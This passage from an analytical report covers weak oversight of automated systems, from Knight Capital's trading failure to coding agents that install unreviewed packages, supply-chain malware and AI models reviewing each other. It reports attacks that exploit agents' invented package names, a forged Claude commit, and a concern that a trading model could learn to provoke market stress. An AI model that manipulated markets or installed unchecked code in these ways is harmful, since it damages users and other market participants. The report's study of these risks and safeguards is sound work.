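From 8:01 that morning, Knight's computers sent a group of employees 97 automatic warning emails with the message "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30, because Knight hadn't set up these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. An hour and a half was plenty of time to find one faulty server, but as with the delays in the NHS programme, the time could protect people only if someone used it to check.

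After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. If the positions had grown evenly, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too quickly for a person watching a screen to stop trading at the limit, though software could have done so.

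The staff then suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which turned on Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians tried to repair it while it traded.

Knight's case complicates the argument that firms skip checks because outsiders bear the damage. Some outsiders got bad prices that morning, but Knight itself took an enormous loss, and checking its eight servers a second time would have taken almost no effort. Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when a desk mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking what else could send bad orders.

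### Checks, price bands and halts

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or seems to be a duplicate. A broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

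Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the software that sent out orders failed. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

According to *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading*, the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, already required automatic screening of orders against risk limits. In 2015 it proposed adding checks at the trading firm, the broker and the exchange, so that an error would have to get past all three. The proposal drew 54 comment letters before the agency withdrew it in 2020, according to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). Later that year, the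 agency adopted broad principles that leave exchanges to design their own controls.

American stock exchanges now also use price bands. Each share can trade only within a certain distance of its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% for the largest companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A separate circuit breaker stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day.

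It is hard to say how well pre-trade checks work, because a blocked order leaves no crash to study and firms don't publish what they block. The evidence on halts is easier to find, and it is mixed:

- On 24 August 2015, price bands caused nearly 1,300 halts in American shares and funds. Many were in funds that hold other shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when some of the shares inside it weren't trading.
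- In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four days, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before the next limit. Regulators then suspended the rule.
- In October 2016 the pound fell sharply in a few minutes. The Bank of England identified pauses in CME's trading as a possible amplifier, as The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* reports. Traders elsewhere used CME's futures price as a guide and could no longer see it.
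- In March 2020 the market-wide breaker stopped American share trading on four days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though prices kept falling on some of those days, as they should if the news is bad.

Trading halts seem to help most when the problem is a temporary shortage of buyers and when they cover all the closely linked markets. They can do harm when traders expect them or when they remove a price that others depend on.

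### AI agents at the trading desk

Language models are too slow for high-frequency trading. They usually take seconds to answer, while races between the fastest firms last millionths of a second. They are more likely to take over work that people still do, such as reading the news, choosing a strategy and deciding when to change it. An agent could choose the trade and leave an ordinary program to carry it out.

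There are signs that this has started. The trading category at least doubled its share of Anthropic's API sample by February 2026. It includes watching markets, proposing specific investments and telling traders about market conditions. A person may still make the decision in much of this work, and Anthropic doesn't give the category's starting share.

Alpaca, a brokerage whose customers can trade through an API, also reports more activity from agents. According to Osmonbekov, its monthly API calls "grew from single digits" in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026 because of agents. This could mean that calls grew by 30% a month, which would more than double them in three months, or that agents made 30% of them. Either would be a big change, but an API call may be only a price request, not a trade. *Agentic AI traffic from financial services industry doubles in a single month* (Hale, 2026) describes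 a similar surge, though financial services include banking and insurance as well as trading.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of the same AI models could lead firms to take similar positions and sell at the same time. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

The limits that came out of the Knight affair would not stop many agents from selling at once. Suppose 1,500 investors have agents built on the same model. The agents read the same news, and each sells 50 contracts. Together they sell 75,000, as many as the mutual fund did in 2010, without any of them coming near its own limit. A market-wide halt could still interrupt the fall.

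### How far the comparison holds

An exchange is a much tidier place for machines to trade than the market for AI services.

| | Futures exchange | Most AI agent services |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Identical contracts | Output that varies with each request |
| Price | One public list of offers | A separate price from each seller |
| If a trader can't pay | A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and covers the loss | The seller or a payment company bears the loss |
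| Stopping trade | The exchange can halt everyone at once | Each provider can stop only its own service |
| Records | One log of every account's trades | Separate logs at many companies |

An E-mini futures contract is the same whoever sells it, so a trading program never has to judge its quality. An agent that buys a legal summary does have to judge the summary's quality, which helps explain how machines could take over most futures trading while people still check so much other automated work.

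Kirilenko and colleagues used the single log to work out who had sold what, second by second, and to show that the fast traders had behaved normally. If a failure spread through six companies' agents, an investigator would have to collect six sets of records, and some of the companies might refuse to share theirs. No one could have stopped all six companies' agents during the failure, either.

In other ways, agent services are safer than financial markets. Traders in the E-mini all depend on one price, so one seller can hurt everyone within seconds. If an agent buys a bad translation, it doesn't affect the translations other firms have bought. An error spreads widely only if many firms use the same model or supplier, or if one agent's output becomes another's input.

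Errors in agents' output can also last much longer than the flash crash did. The crash was obvious within minutes, and prices recovered because investors still had a good idea of what the shares were worth. When a report contains a wrong figure, there is no price drop to reveal the mistake and no trading to correct it. The firm may find it months later, after other agents have used the figure in their own work.

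## What happens when agents choose, install and approve software?

In software, thousands of firms share the same suppliers. A modern application contains hundreds of packages, which are pieces of reusable code written by outsiders. Packages often rely on other packages, and programs download them from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Coding agents can now choose and install packages and write code around them, and some of that code goes into use before a second person has read it.

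### From publication to release

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to add a way for customers to download receipts as PDFs. The agent finds a public package that makes PDFs, installs it and writes code that uses it. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone can review before merging it into the shop's code.

| Step | Where a person used to look | What can happen now |
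|---|---|---|
| The package's author publishes a new version | The author uploaded it by hand | A build server publishes it automatically |
| The shop selects the package | A programmer compared a few packages and checked who maintained them | The agent uses a name it remembers or finds in a search |
| The shop installs it | A programmer typed the name and saw any warnings | The agent runs the command, and the package may run its own code at once |
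| Somebody reviews the pull request | A colleague read the change | The programmer skims it, another AI reviews it, or nobody does |
| The shop merges and releases the change | A colleague approved it and someone chose when to release it | The programmer or an automatic rule merges it, and a server releases it |

People stopped checking some of these steps long before AI agents arrived. Many authors already let a server publish their packages, and many companies release new code automatically once it passes its tests. Even where people did check, a colleague who read the pull request would see that it added a PDF package but would hardly ever read the package's code. Agents make the most difference at selection, installation and review, where a programmer at least used to see the package's name and decide whether to trust it.

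### Who makes 9.8 trillion downloads?

Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main registry for Java, and sells tools for managing packages. Sonatype's *When OSS Growth Meets Gravity* counts 9.8 trillion downloads from four large registries in 2025.

| Registry | Downloads in 2025 | Growth in a year | New releases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 7.97 trillion | 65% | 11.2 million |
| Maven Central (Java) | 839 billion | 19% | 3.3 million |
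| PyPI (Python) | 805 billion | 51% | 1.5 million |
| NuGet (.NET) | 223 billion | 17% | 2.4 million |

Clearly, not all of the 9.8 trillion package downloads were choices made by people. On Maven Central, more than 86% of downloads come from the three largest cloud providers, which account for about a third of the internet addresses that use the registry. "That's not a million developers," Sonatype's co-founder Brian Fox told SD Times. Maven Central handles less than a tenth of the total, though, and the other registries may have a different mix of users.

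Most of this automation seems to be older than AI agents. When a programmer changes some code, a build server usually rebuilds the whole program and tests it. Many servers keep no packages between builds, so they download every package each time. A firm that runs 1,000 builds a day with 500 packages in each would make 500,000 downloads a day. If its servers kept copies, they might need only a few hundred. Two build tools, Maven and Gradle, account for 81% of Maven Central's traffic, and both were in wide use long before coding agents.

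Agents add to the load, but download records are a poor measure of how much, because an agent that tests its work runs the same build tools as a programmer. If it runs ten tests where the programmer would have run one, downloads can rise tenfold without the firm adopting any new packages. *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), an open letter from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and several registry operators, attributes much of the existing strain to build systems and security scanners. It describes generative and agentic AI as a further source of growth but doesn't estimate its size.

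By May 2026 their warning was stronger. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) said that AI was speeding up both the production and use of packages and "pushing registry management beyond the scale of human action or oversight". PyPI was gaining nearly 900 new packages a day, up from about 356 a day in 2025. Sonatype's count for 2025 is higher, at nearly 590 a day, so the jump may be smaller than it looks. Checking 900 new packages for 15 minutes each would take 225 hours, or a day's work for 28 people, and checking new versions of existing packages would take far longer.

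OpenSSF was asking companies to help pay for the registries, so it had a reason to stress the burden. The growth has made it harder for small teams to find and remove bad packages after publication. It hasn't removed an earlier check, because registries never had enough staff to read every package before publication.

### How much code do agents write?

Public code is easier to study than most AI output because GitHub, which hosts much of it, records each change. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) presents a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had produced by August 2025. The dataset leaves out most pull requests by people, so it can't be used to calculate agents' share of pull requests. In other counts, that share ranges from about 5% to 30%.

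| What was counted | When | Share with signs of AI agents or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests on public GitHub | 2025 | About 10% |
| Projects with any trace of a coding agent | February 2026 | 22% to 29% |
| Changes to the code behind the most widely used packages | July 2026 | 5.3% |
| Pull requests in 32 programming languages | October 2026 | 30.1% |
| A sample of 1,990 recent pull requests | Late November 2026 | 17.8% |

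The figures differ partly because one counts projects and another counts changes. The projects figure comes from *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), which searched 128,018 projects for signs of agents, such as a file of instructions for Claude Code. A project whose programmers tried an agent once counts as much as one that agents wrote almost entirely.

Agents' pull requests, unlike people's, are mostly in projects with very few stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) note this in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, which also cites the 10% estimate. In Li and colleagues' dataset, only 3.6% of the pull requests went to projects with more than 100 stars. Many of the projects with few stars are probably personal experiments that nobody else will ever install.

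Agents' share is lower in the code behind the most widely used packages, which matters more to other people. In July 2026, 5.3% of commits (saved changes) to this code carried an explicit sign of AI, up from 0.5% the previous August. In over 90% of those, a person made the commit and credited an AI tool with helping. Agents working under their own names made about 0.4% of commits, roughly the same share as a year earlier. So the growth has come from programmers who use AI and say so, which suggests a person is still closely involved in most of these changes.

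The last two figures in the table come from Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an index of coding agents. The 30.1% covers a whole month, but only projects in the 32 languages Amplifying tracks. The 17.8% covers all public pull requests in two short windows, one of them on a Sunday. In a separate count for a single weekday, Claude Code alone had marked 17.5% of all new public pull requests, which suggests that the choice of languages explains more of the gap between the two figures than the timing does. A further 7.4% of the November sample came from dependency bots, which propose package updates and mostly follow fixed rules.

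All these shares could be too low, because agents don't always leave a trace. A programmer can switch off the signature that Claude Code adds to its commits, and OpenAI's Codex leaves no public mark when someone runs it from the command line. The shares also exclude private company code.

### Does anyone review it?

Amplifying's *Autonomy* reports that 54.5% of merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer. The figure comes from 268 pull requests between mid-July and mid-August 2026, in projects that had at least ten stars or belonged to an organisation. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. Amplifying's December edition gives 56%, but this isn't evidence of a rise because the period it covers is only two weeks later and mostly overlaps the first.

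People reviewed 79.5% of merged pull requests from GitHub Copilot, 44.4% of those from Claude Code and 32% of those from Codex. These figures are rough because Amplifying publishes rates based on as few as ten pull requests. They may also reflect who uses each product, since a company with strict review rules is likely to apply them to any agent.

Amplifying counts a review only if it comes from someone other than the pull request's author, so a person may have read code that had "no human reviewer". If a programmer asks Claude Code for a change, reads every line and merges it alone, the change counts as unreviewed, just like one the programmer never opened.

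A larger study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict Amplifying. It found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same share as for people's pull requests. Teams seem to have often merged agents' work without review at first, then begun to review it as often as people's work.

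The two results are easier to reconcile if we look at who did the reviewing. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who had asked for the work was the only person who reviewed it in 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human ones. Adding 40% to the 14% of agent pull requests that nobody reviewed gives 54%, almost exactly Amplifying's figure. The close match is partly luck, since the two percentages cover different periods and perhaps different sets of pull requests. But the definition of independent review clearly matters a lot. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, and less if that developer counts as an author checking their own work.

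*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) also found that one person usually handles the review alone. In 78.9% of agent pull requests from May to July 2025, a single developer reviewed and changed the agent's code. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the code without changing it, and only 11.3% involved two or more people. The projects all had at least 100 stars, so they should have had more people available than most projects.

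More agent output didn't lead to more reviewers. Raida told Help Net Security that even small teams with over 30 agent pull requests in the three months mostly kept to one reviewer. Pull requests with one reviewer and those with several people involved were merged at almost the same rate, 81.2% and 80.3%. A second reviewer may still be useful, because groups worked more on fixes while lone developers worked more on new features, and a second reviewer may improve a change without rejecting it.

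### How closely do reviewers look?

Most agent pull requests get little discussion. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 that projects had accepted and found review comments on 1,501, or 22%. But little discussion is also common for pull requests written by people. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study in which the typical pull request had no comments on specific lines of code, whether an agent or a person wrote it. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and leave no comments.

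*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over time, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests during about seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Line-by-line comments fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews, and they fell most among the reviewers who became more approving.

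Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attribute to longer queues rather than slower reading. Over the same months, approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

But the agents also improved during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality, so they can't rule this out. Researchers could separate the two explanations by slipping known faults into agents' pull requests, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and checking whether experienced reviewers catch fewer of the faults.

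Yu and colleagues' findings and Agarwal and colleagues' findings can both be true. A project might start to require a reviewer for every agent pull request while reviewers spend less time on each one. Review coverage would then rise without people catching many more faults.

Popescu and colleagues found that, after merging, later changes replaced or removed more of agents' code than of people's. Agents' code may have more faults, or people may be using agents on young projects where everything changes quickly. Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than those made by people alone, so each one takes more effort to review.

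Pull requests from Devin, another coding agent, typically took 1.8 hours to merge with human review and 20 minutes without it, according to Amplifying. Some of that gap may exist because people skip review for small, simple changes.

Some projects have responded by limiting pull requests. GitHub now lets a project cap the number of open pull requests from outsiders, with exceptions for people it trusts, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). A cap keeps the queue short, but it also shuts out newcomers with useful fixes. The paper also examines 44 documents that take a position on the future of pull requests. Twelve propose restricting who can submit them, 11 propose replacing them, and only one proposes eliminating human review.

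### When an agent gets a package wrong

A language model can invent the name of a package, because it produces plausible text and a plausible name may not be real. An agent that needs to read bank statements might try to install "bank-statement-reader". If nobody has registered that name, the installation fails and the agent tries something else.

Anyone can usually register an unused package name, so if models keep inventing the same one, an attacker can claim it and upload malware. The installation then works, so the agent's mistake looks like a correct answer. A programmer who visited the package's page might notice that it was a week old and had no users. An agent can check this too, but only if somebody has told it to or built the check into its tools.

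Agents can also give bad advice about real packages. Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* tested GPT-5, a model from 2025, on 36,870 upgrade decisions, and 27.76% of its recommendations were for versions that didn't exist. Sonatype's follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, tested newer models, and the best of them made up about one in 16 of the versions it recommended. Both results are out of date, because developers have since released stronger models. The models also had to answer from memory, while an agent with access to the registry can look up which versions exist.

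Invented versions are mostly a nuisance, because the installation fails and somebody notices. A real version with a known security flaw is worse, because it installs without an error. As models in the follow-up became less likely to invent versions, they recommended no change more often, in about 33% of cases, up from 17%. This was usually harmless, since 93% to 95% of those recommendations were for packages with no known flaws. But the most cautious models still left 800 to 900 serious flaws in place across the test. Sonatype sells a product that supplies agents with up-to-date package information, so it benefits from showing that they need it.

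### Malware that spreads itself

Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that appeared on npm in September 2025, can spread even when no one picks the wrong package. When a developer or a build server installs an infected package, the malware runs and searches the computer for passwords and access keys. If it finds a key for publishing on npm, it adds itself to the developer's other packages and publishes new versions, which infect the computers that install them. "Once the first person got compromised, there was no stopping it," a researcher told KrebsOnSecurity (2025). A later wave infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in under a day, according to CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before*.

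Attacks in 2026 were faster still. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious package versions within six minutes, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The packages belonged to TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. InfoQ (2026) reports that outside researchers noticed the attack within roughly 20 minutes and that TanStack worked with npm's security staff to remove the packages.

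Twenty minutes is quick for people, but the first burst was over by then. By the end of the day, the malware had reached 169 npm packages. On 19 May, another wave published 639 malicious versions in about an hour. At ten minutes per version, a person would need 14 hours to inspect the 84 from TanStack alone. No registry team could check versions as fast as this malware publishes them, so staff have to remove most malicious versions after some users have installed them.

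The TanStack attackers tampered with stored files that the project's build server later reused. Reviewing pull requests wouldn't have stopped them, because the malicious code never went through a merge. The packages carried valid certificates of origin because TanStack's own system had built them. In June, attackers also got around code review at Red Hat by using an employee's account. So a firm that reviews every line its agents write can still install malware from a supplier it has trusted for years.

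Agents add new ways for such attacks to succeed. In the TanStack attack, a malicious change listed Claude as its author, which might look ordinary in a project where Claude commits code every day. Unit 42 found that another npm worm, in August 2026, used AI coding tools to stay on the computers it had infected. But build servers also install packages without a person checking them, and Unit 42's counts don't separate infections that began on those servers from infections that began with an agent. For now, the attacks are better evidence about automatic installation in general than about AI agents.

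### Fixes also arrive faster

Automatic installation also protects people. When a package's author fixes a security flaw, a dependency bot can open a pull request in each project that uses the package, often before anyone there has heard of the flaw. If a project's tests pass, the fix can be in use within minutes.

The same route can deliver malware, as the 19 May attack showed. The attackers gave their malicious versions higher numbers than the genuine ones so that projects set to accept new versions would install them automatically. Waiting a few days before each update would avoid most malware of this kind, but it would also delay security fixes.

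AI also helps people find flaws that have gone unnoticed for years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that AI helped detect sweeping vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used for websites around the world. In November, the security startup Calif used AI to help find a serious bug in Java. Oracle, which owns Java, released a fix, and American authorities urged organisations to install it.

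If defenders find a flaw first, they can fix it before anyone exploits it. But publishing the fix also shows attackers where to look. Google has reported that criminals use AI to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it repairs. Once a patch is out, an organisation that hasn't installed it may be in more danger than before anyone found the flaw. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at repairing them.

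### Too many fixes to absorb

Someone has to install these repairs without breaking the systems that need them. On 17 November 2026, a network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified messages went down during what the agency called routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to the PHP flaws, saying that patching them had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected.

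The NSA's outage was one of several that month. Microsoft's email and office tools failed, JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. The evidence doesn't support blaming AI for all of them. The government and the companies said they had no sign of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. The NSA outage is the one most clearly linked to flaws that AI helped find, though Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that PHP repairs also caused some other, limited disruptions.

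We can't tell from one official's explanation how common such failures are, but the underlying problem is simple. If a company's staff can test and install 20 fixes a week, they can keep up when 15 arrive. If AI doubles that to 30, the company falls behind by 10 a week and has about 130 known, unrepaired flaws after three months. It can install fixes with less testing and risk an outage, or test them properly and leave the flaws open for longer.

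A single flaw can take up a large part of that capacity. OpenSSF estimates that repairing Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2021 in a common piece of Java software, took about 10% of a year's security effort across the industry. Most flaws need much less work, but AI lets people find more of them without hiring anyone, while installing more repairs often requires more staff.

The human adoption bottleneck therefore has different effects on repairs than on new products. A hospital that puts off buying an AI tool keeps using a method its staff know, whereas a company that puts off a security fix keeps running software it knows is faulty, and attackers may know about the fault too.

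Agents could do some of the work by finding every system that needs a fix, testing the fix on a copy and reporting what breaks. That would shorten the queue, but a copy rarely behaves exactly like the real system. Some faults also take a long time to appear. Microsoft traced part of its November outage to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer.

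## What can replace human review when agents consume the output?

An agent can test a software fix on a copy of the system, but someone still has to decide whether the test was good enough. In mathematics, a computer can make that decision if someone writes the proof in a language it can check.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, and mathematicians call such a collection of symmetries a group. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete is about 15,000 pages long, spread across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

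In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the Enormous Theorem's proof that a computer can check from beginning to end. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) explains that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming language for exact mathematical statements and proofs. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 1,500 working days to finish it.

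Nobody has to read the proof, because Lean's kernel, its core program, checks every logical step. It makes no difference whether a great mathematician or an unreliable agent wrote the step. People still have to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, since a correct proof of the wrong statement would also pass. For the classification of finite simple groups, they would check that "simple group" means what mathematicians mean by it, and that the list in Lean has the right infinite families and the right 26 exceptional groups. That takes expertise, but far less time than reading the proof.

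The work also exposed mistakes in the published articles that human reviewers had missed. Most were small, such as typing errors or missing assumptions, but Axiom lists 34 departures from the published record that are more notable. The most substantial concerns the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* uses a different argument.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how dozens of agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September. A team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof with more general tools. Writing such a proof still takes a lot of computing, but anyone who distrusts Anthropic can rerun the check.

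### Why most services have no such test

A theorem states exactly what its proof has to establish, but a firm that buys a translation has no comparably exact statement of what a good translation is. A program could check that every paragraph is there and that the names and figures match, but a translation can pass those checks and still reverse the meaning of a contract clause.

Even an exact rule can be the wrong one. Suppose a firm requires proof that its purchasing agent will never make a payment above $100. Even if the proof is correct, the agent can still make 50 payments of $100 to the same fraudster.

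Catalini and colleagues use "easy verification" for work that takes much less effort to check than to understand fully, such as mathematical proofs. Corporate strategy is at the other extreme, because an agent can write a persuasive plan and improve the next quarter's figures while the plan's faults take years to appear. Catalini and colleagues compare this to thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before anyone could verify its long-term side effects.

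Most services fall between these extremes. For a customs form, a program can check that the sums add up and that the product codes exist, but a person may have to decide whether a heated jacket counts as clothing or as an electrical appliance. Automating the checks gives the person more time for such decisions, unless the firm assumes that a form that passes the checks is entirely correct.

### Can one AI check another?

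Where there is no exact test, a second AI model can review the first one's work. It can read every output at any hour and costs much less than a human reviewer. Its usefulness as a safeguard depends heavily on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first model.

Suppose one model gets 10% of its outputs wrong and a second model reviews them, missing 10% of the errors. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 1% of outputs are wrong and get through. But if half of the first model's errors come from blind spots the reviewer shares, the reviewer misses all of those (5% of outputs) and a tenth of the rest (0.5%), so 5.5% get through. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spots can't bring that below 5%, because they all miss the same errors.

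| AI reviewers | Wrong outputs that get through, unrelated mistakes | Wrong outputs that get through, half of blind spots shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 1% | 5.5% |
| Two | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| Three | 0.01% | 5.005% |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and suggests that their errors overlap heavily. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but the most accurate models did so even when they came from different developers. Using another company's model as the reviewer may therefore help less than one would hope.

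In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. But we can't fill in the table from these studies. Kim's models were answering questions, and a model may notice a mistake in another model's answer that it would have made itself. All the models studied are also old by now.

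Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that experimenters had planted. This shows that the check catches obviously dangerous commands, but not that it catches the mistakes a coding agent is likely to make on its own.

A firm can estimate how much its models' mistakes overlap by having people check a sample of what the AI reviewer approved. In the example with one reviewer, assuming it never rejects good work, about 1.1% of approved outputs are wrong if the models' mistakes are unrelated, and about 5.8% if the models share half their blind spots. In a sample of 200, a person who recognised every fault would find about two in the first case and about 12 in the second. Catalini and colleagues warn that without this kind of sample, the amount of work that counts as checked can look adequate while more errors get through.

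It also helps to give the reviewer evidence that the first agent didn't use. If a programmer's agent misunderstands how a shop calculates tax, a similar model reviewing the code may make the same assumption. Comparing the program's totals with last year's tax return would expose the mistake even if both models were wrong.

### Limits on spending and speed

Some errors will get past any reviewer, so it makes sense to limit the damage they can do. A spending cap blocks the payment that a person would have questioned. A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time, which gives a person or monitoring program a chance to react.

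If an agent has a daily spending cap of $50 and can make ten one-cent payments a second, a hijacker could spend the full $50 in a little over eight minutes. With a rate limit of one payment a second, that would take 83 minutes. The cap limits how much the owner can lose in a day, and the rate limit reduces how much is lost before someone notices.

Software has to enforce these limits, as Knight Capital learned when an account with a $2 million limit grew to billions. But a spending cap protects only money. An agent that emails a customer database to a stranger may spend less than a cent. To prevent that, the owner has to restrict which files the agent can open and where it can send them, but those restrictions can also stop it from doing useful work.

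A cap on each agent doesn't limit what the agents do together, as with trading agents built on the same model. Outside an exchange, nobody can halt them all at once. Halting an agent can also cause problems. A trader can hold a futures contract through a five-second pause, but an agent that stops halfway through booking a holiday may leave a family with flights and no hotel. Developers have to decide beforehand which unfinished jobs an agent should complete and which it should undo.

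### Waiting before installing a package

A firm can set its software to refuse any package version less than, say, three days old. The installation tool pnpm, which many JavaScript programmers use, added a setting for this in September 2025. Cautious programmers have long waited for others to try a new version first, and the setting makes that wait automatic.

A three-day wait would have been more than enough for the TanStack attack, which outside researchers noticed within about 20 minutes. It would not have been enough in 2024, when a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, was public for about five weeks before an engineer found it. Attackers can also write malware that does nothing until the usual waiting period is over.

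If every firm waits three days before using a new package, ordinary bugs may go unnoticed because nobody has tried it. Gans raises this objection to slow adoption in general. It applies less to malware, since security researchers scan new packages whether or not they plan to use them.

Urgent security fixes need an exception to the waiting period, and attackers will try to use it by describing their malware as a fix. A firm could let a version skip the wait only when an independent security notice names it. But somebody has to maintain the list of trusted notices, and a fix may come out before its notice does.

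### Identity and records

A firm learns how reliable a supplier is by using it for years, but agents may deal with each other only once. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents carry signed digital credentials, much as a plumber carries a licence. For example, a marketplace could certify that a seller's agent has completed 500 jobs. The buyer's agent would check the signature, but it would also have to decide whether to trust the marketplace. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that cheat and perhaps ban trade with unregistered ones.

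Revoking a credential deters only sellers that would lose something by starting again. Tomašev and colleagues describe a type of identity for temporary agents that needs no registration. This is convenient for a single job, but it also lets a fraudster take a new name every day. One person can also create thousands of agents that recommend each other. Ten addresses produced 38% of the agent ratings that ASPERN collected, which shows how easily a few participants can dominate a reputation system.

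One remedy is to require proof that each account belongs to a different person. Some systems scan people's irises, and others ask verified members to vouch for new ones. This makes fake crowds harder to create, but a real person can still sell bad forecasts.

After something has gone wrong, a tamper-evident log can show which model did the job, what data and tools it used and who approved it. Catalini and colleagues argue that such logs make checking cheaper, so buyers should be willing to pay more for output that comes with one. However, a log can show exactly how an agent arrived at a figure without showing that the figure is wrong. A log also doesn't help if nobody reads it, as happened with Knight Capital's warning emails.

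### Making somebody pay for mistakes

Liability takes away a firm's reason to skip checks that mostly protect outsiders, though it doesn't check any output itself. A court or regulator wouldn't have to know which check works best, because the firm would have a reason to find out.

The threat of a lawsuit is weaker when a firm couldn't pay the damages. A startup with $1 million in assets can lose at most $1 million, however much harm its agent does. Catalini and colleagues therefore list mandatory insurance alongside strict liability, which makes a firm responsible even if it wasn't careless. They expect suppliers of agents to begin selling guaranteed results and to pay when an agent gets something wrong.

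Insurance still requires review, because an insurer has to tell careful firms from careless ones to charge the careful ones less. If it can't, both pay the same premium, and a firm can again save money by skipping the checks. Insurers would need experts to inspect their customers' agents, and Catalini and colleagues think those experts may end up in a few dominant companies with enough capital to cover large losses. Smaller firms might then have little choice about whose terms they accept.

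Insurers also depend on their customers not all having accidents at once. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, their combined losses average $10 million a year. When the accidents are unrelated, the total will hardly ever exceed $20 million. But if all the firms use one model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average is the same, but the insurer needs a much larger reserve. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain business policies.

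Liability works worst when harm is slow to appear or hard to trace. For example, if an AI tutor gives away the answers, parents will struggle to prove the cause by the time they notice the effects.

### Markets with a boundary

Tomašev and colleagues would also limit how far trouble among agents can spread. They call a set of markets where agents trade with each other a "sandbox economy", which is permeable if events inside it easily affect the economy outside. They expect a highly permeable one to emerge unplanned unless people deliberately design something else.

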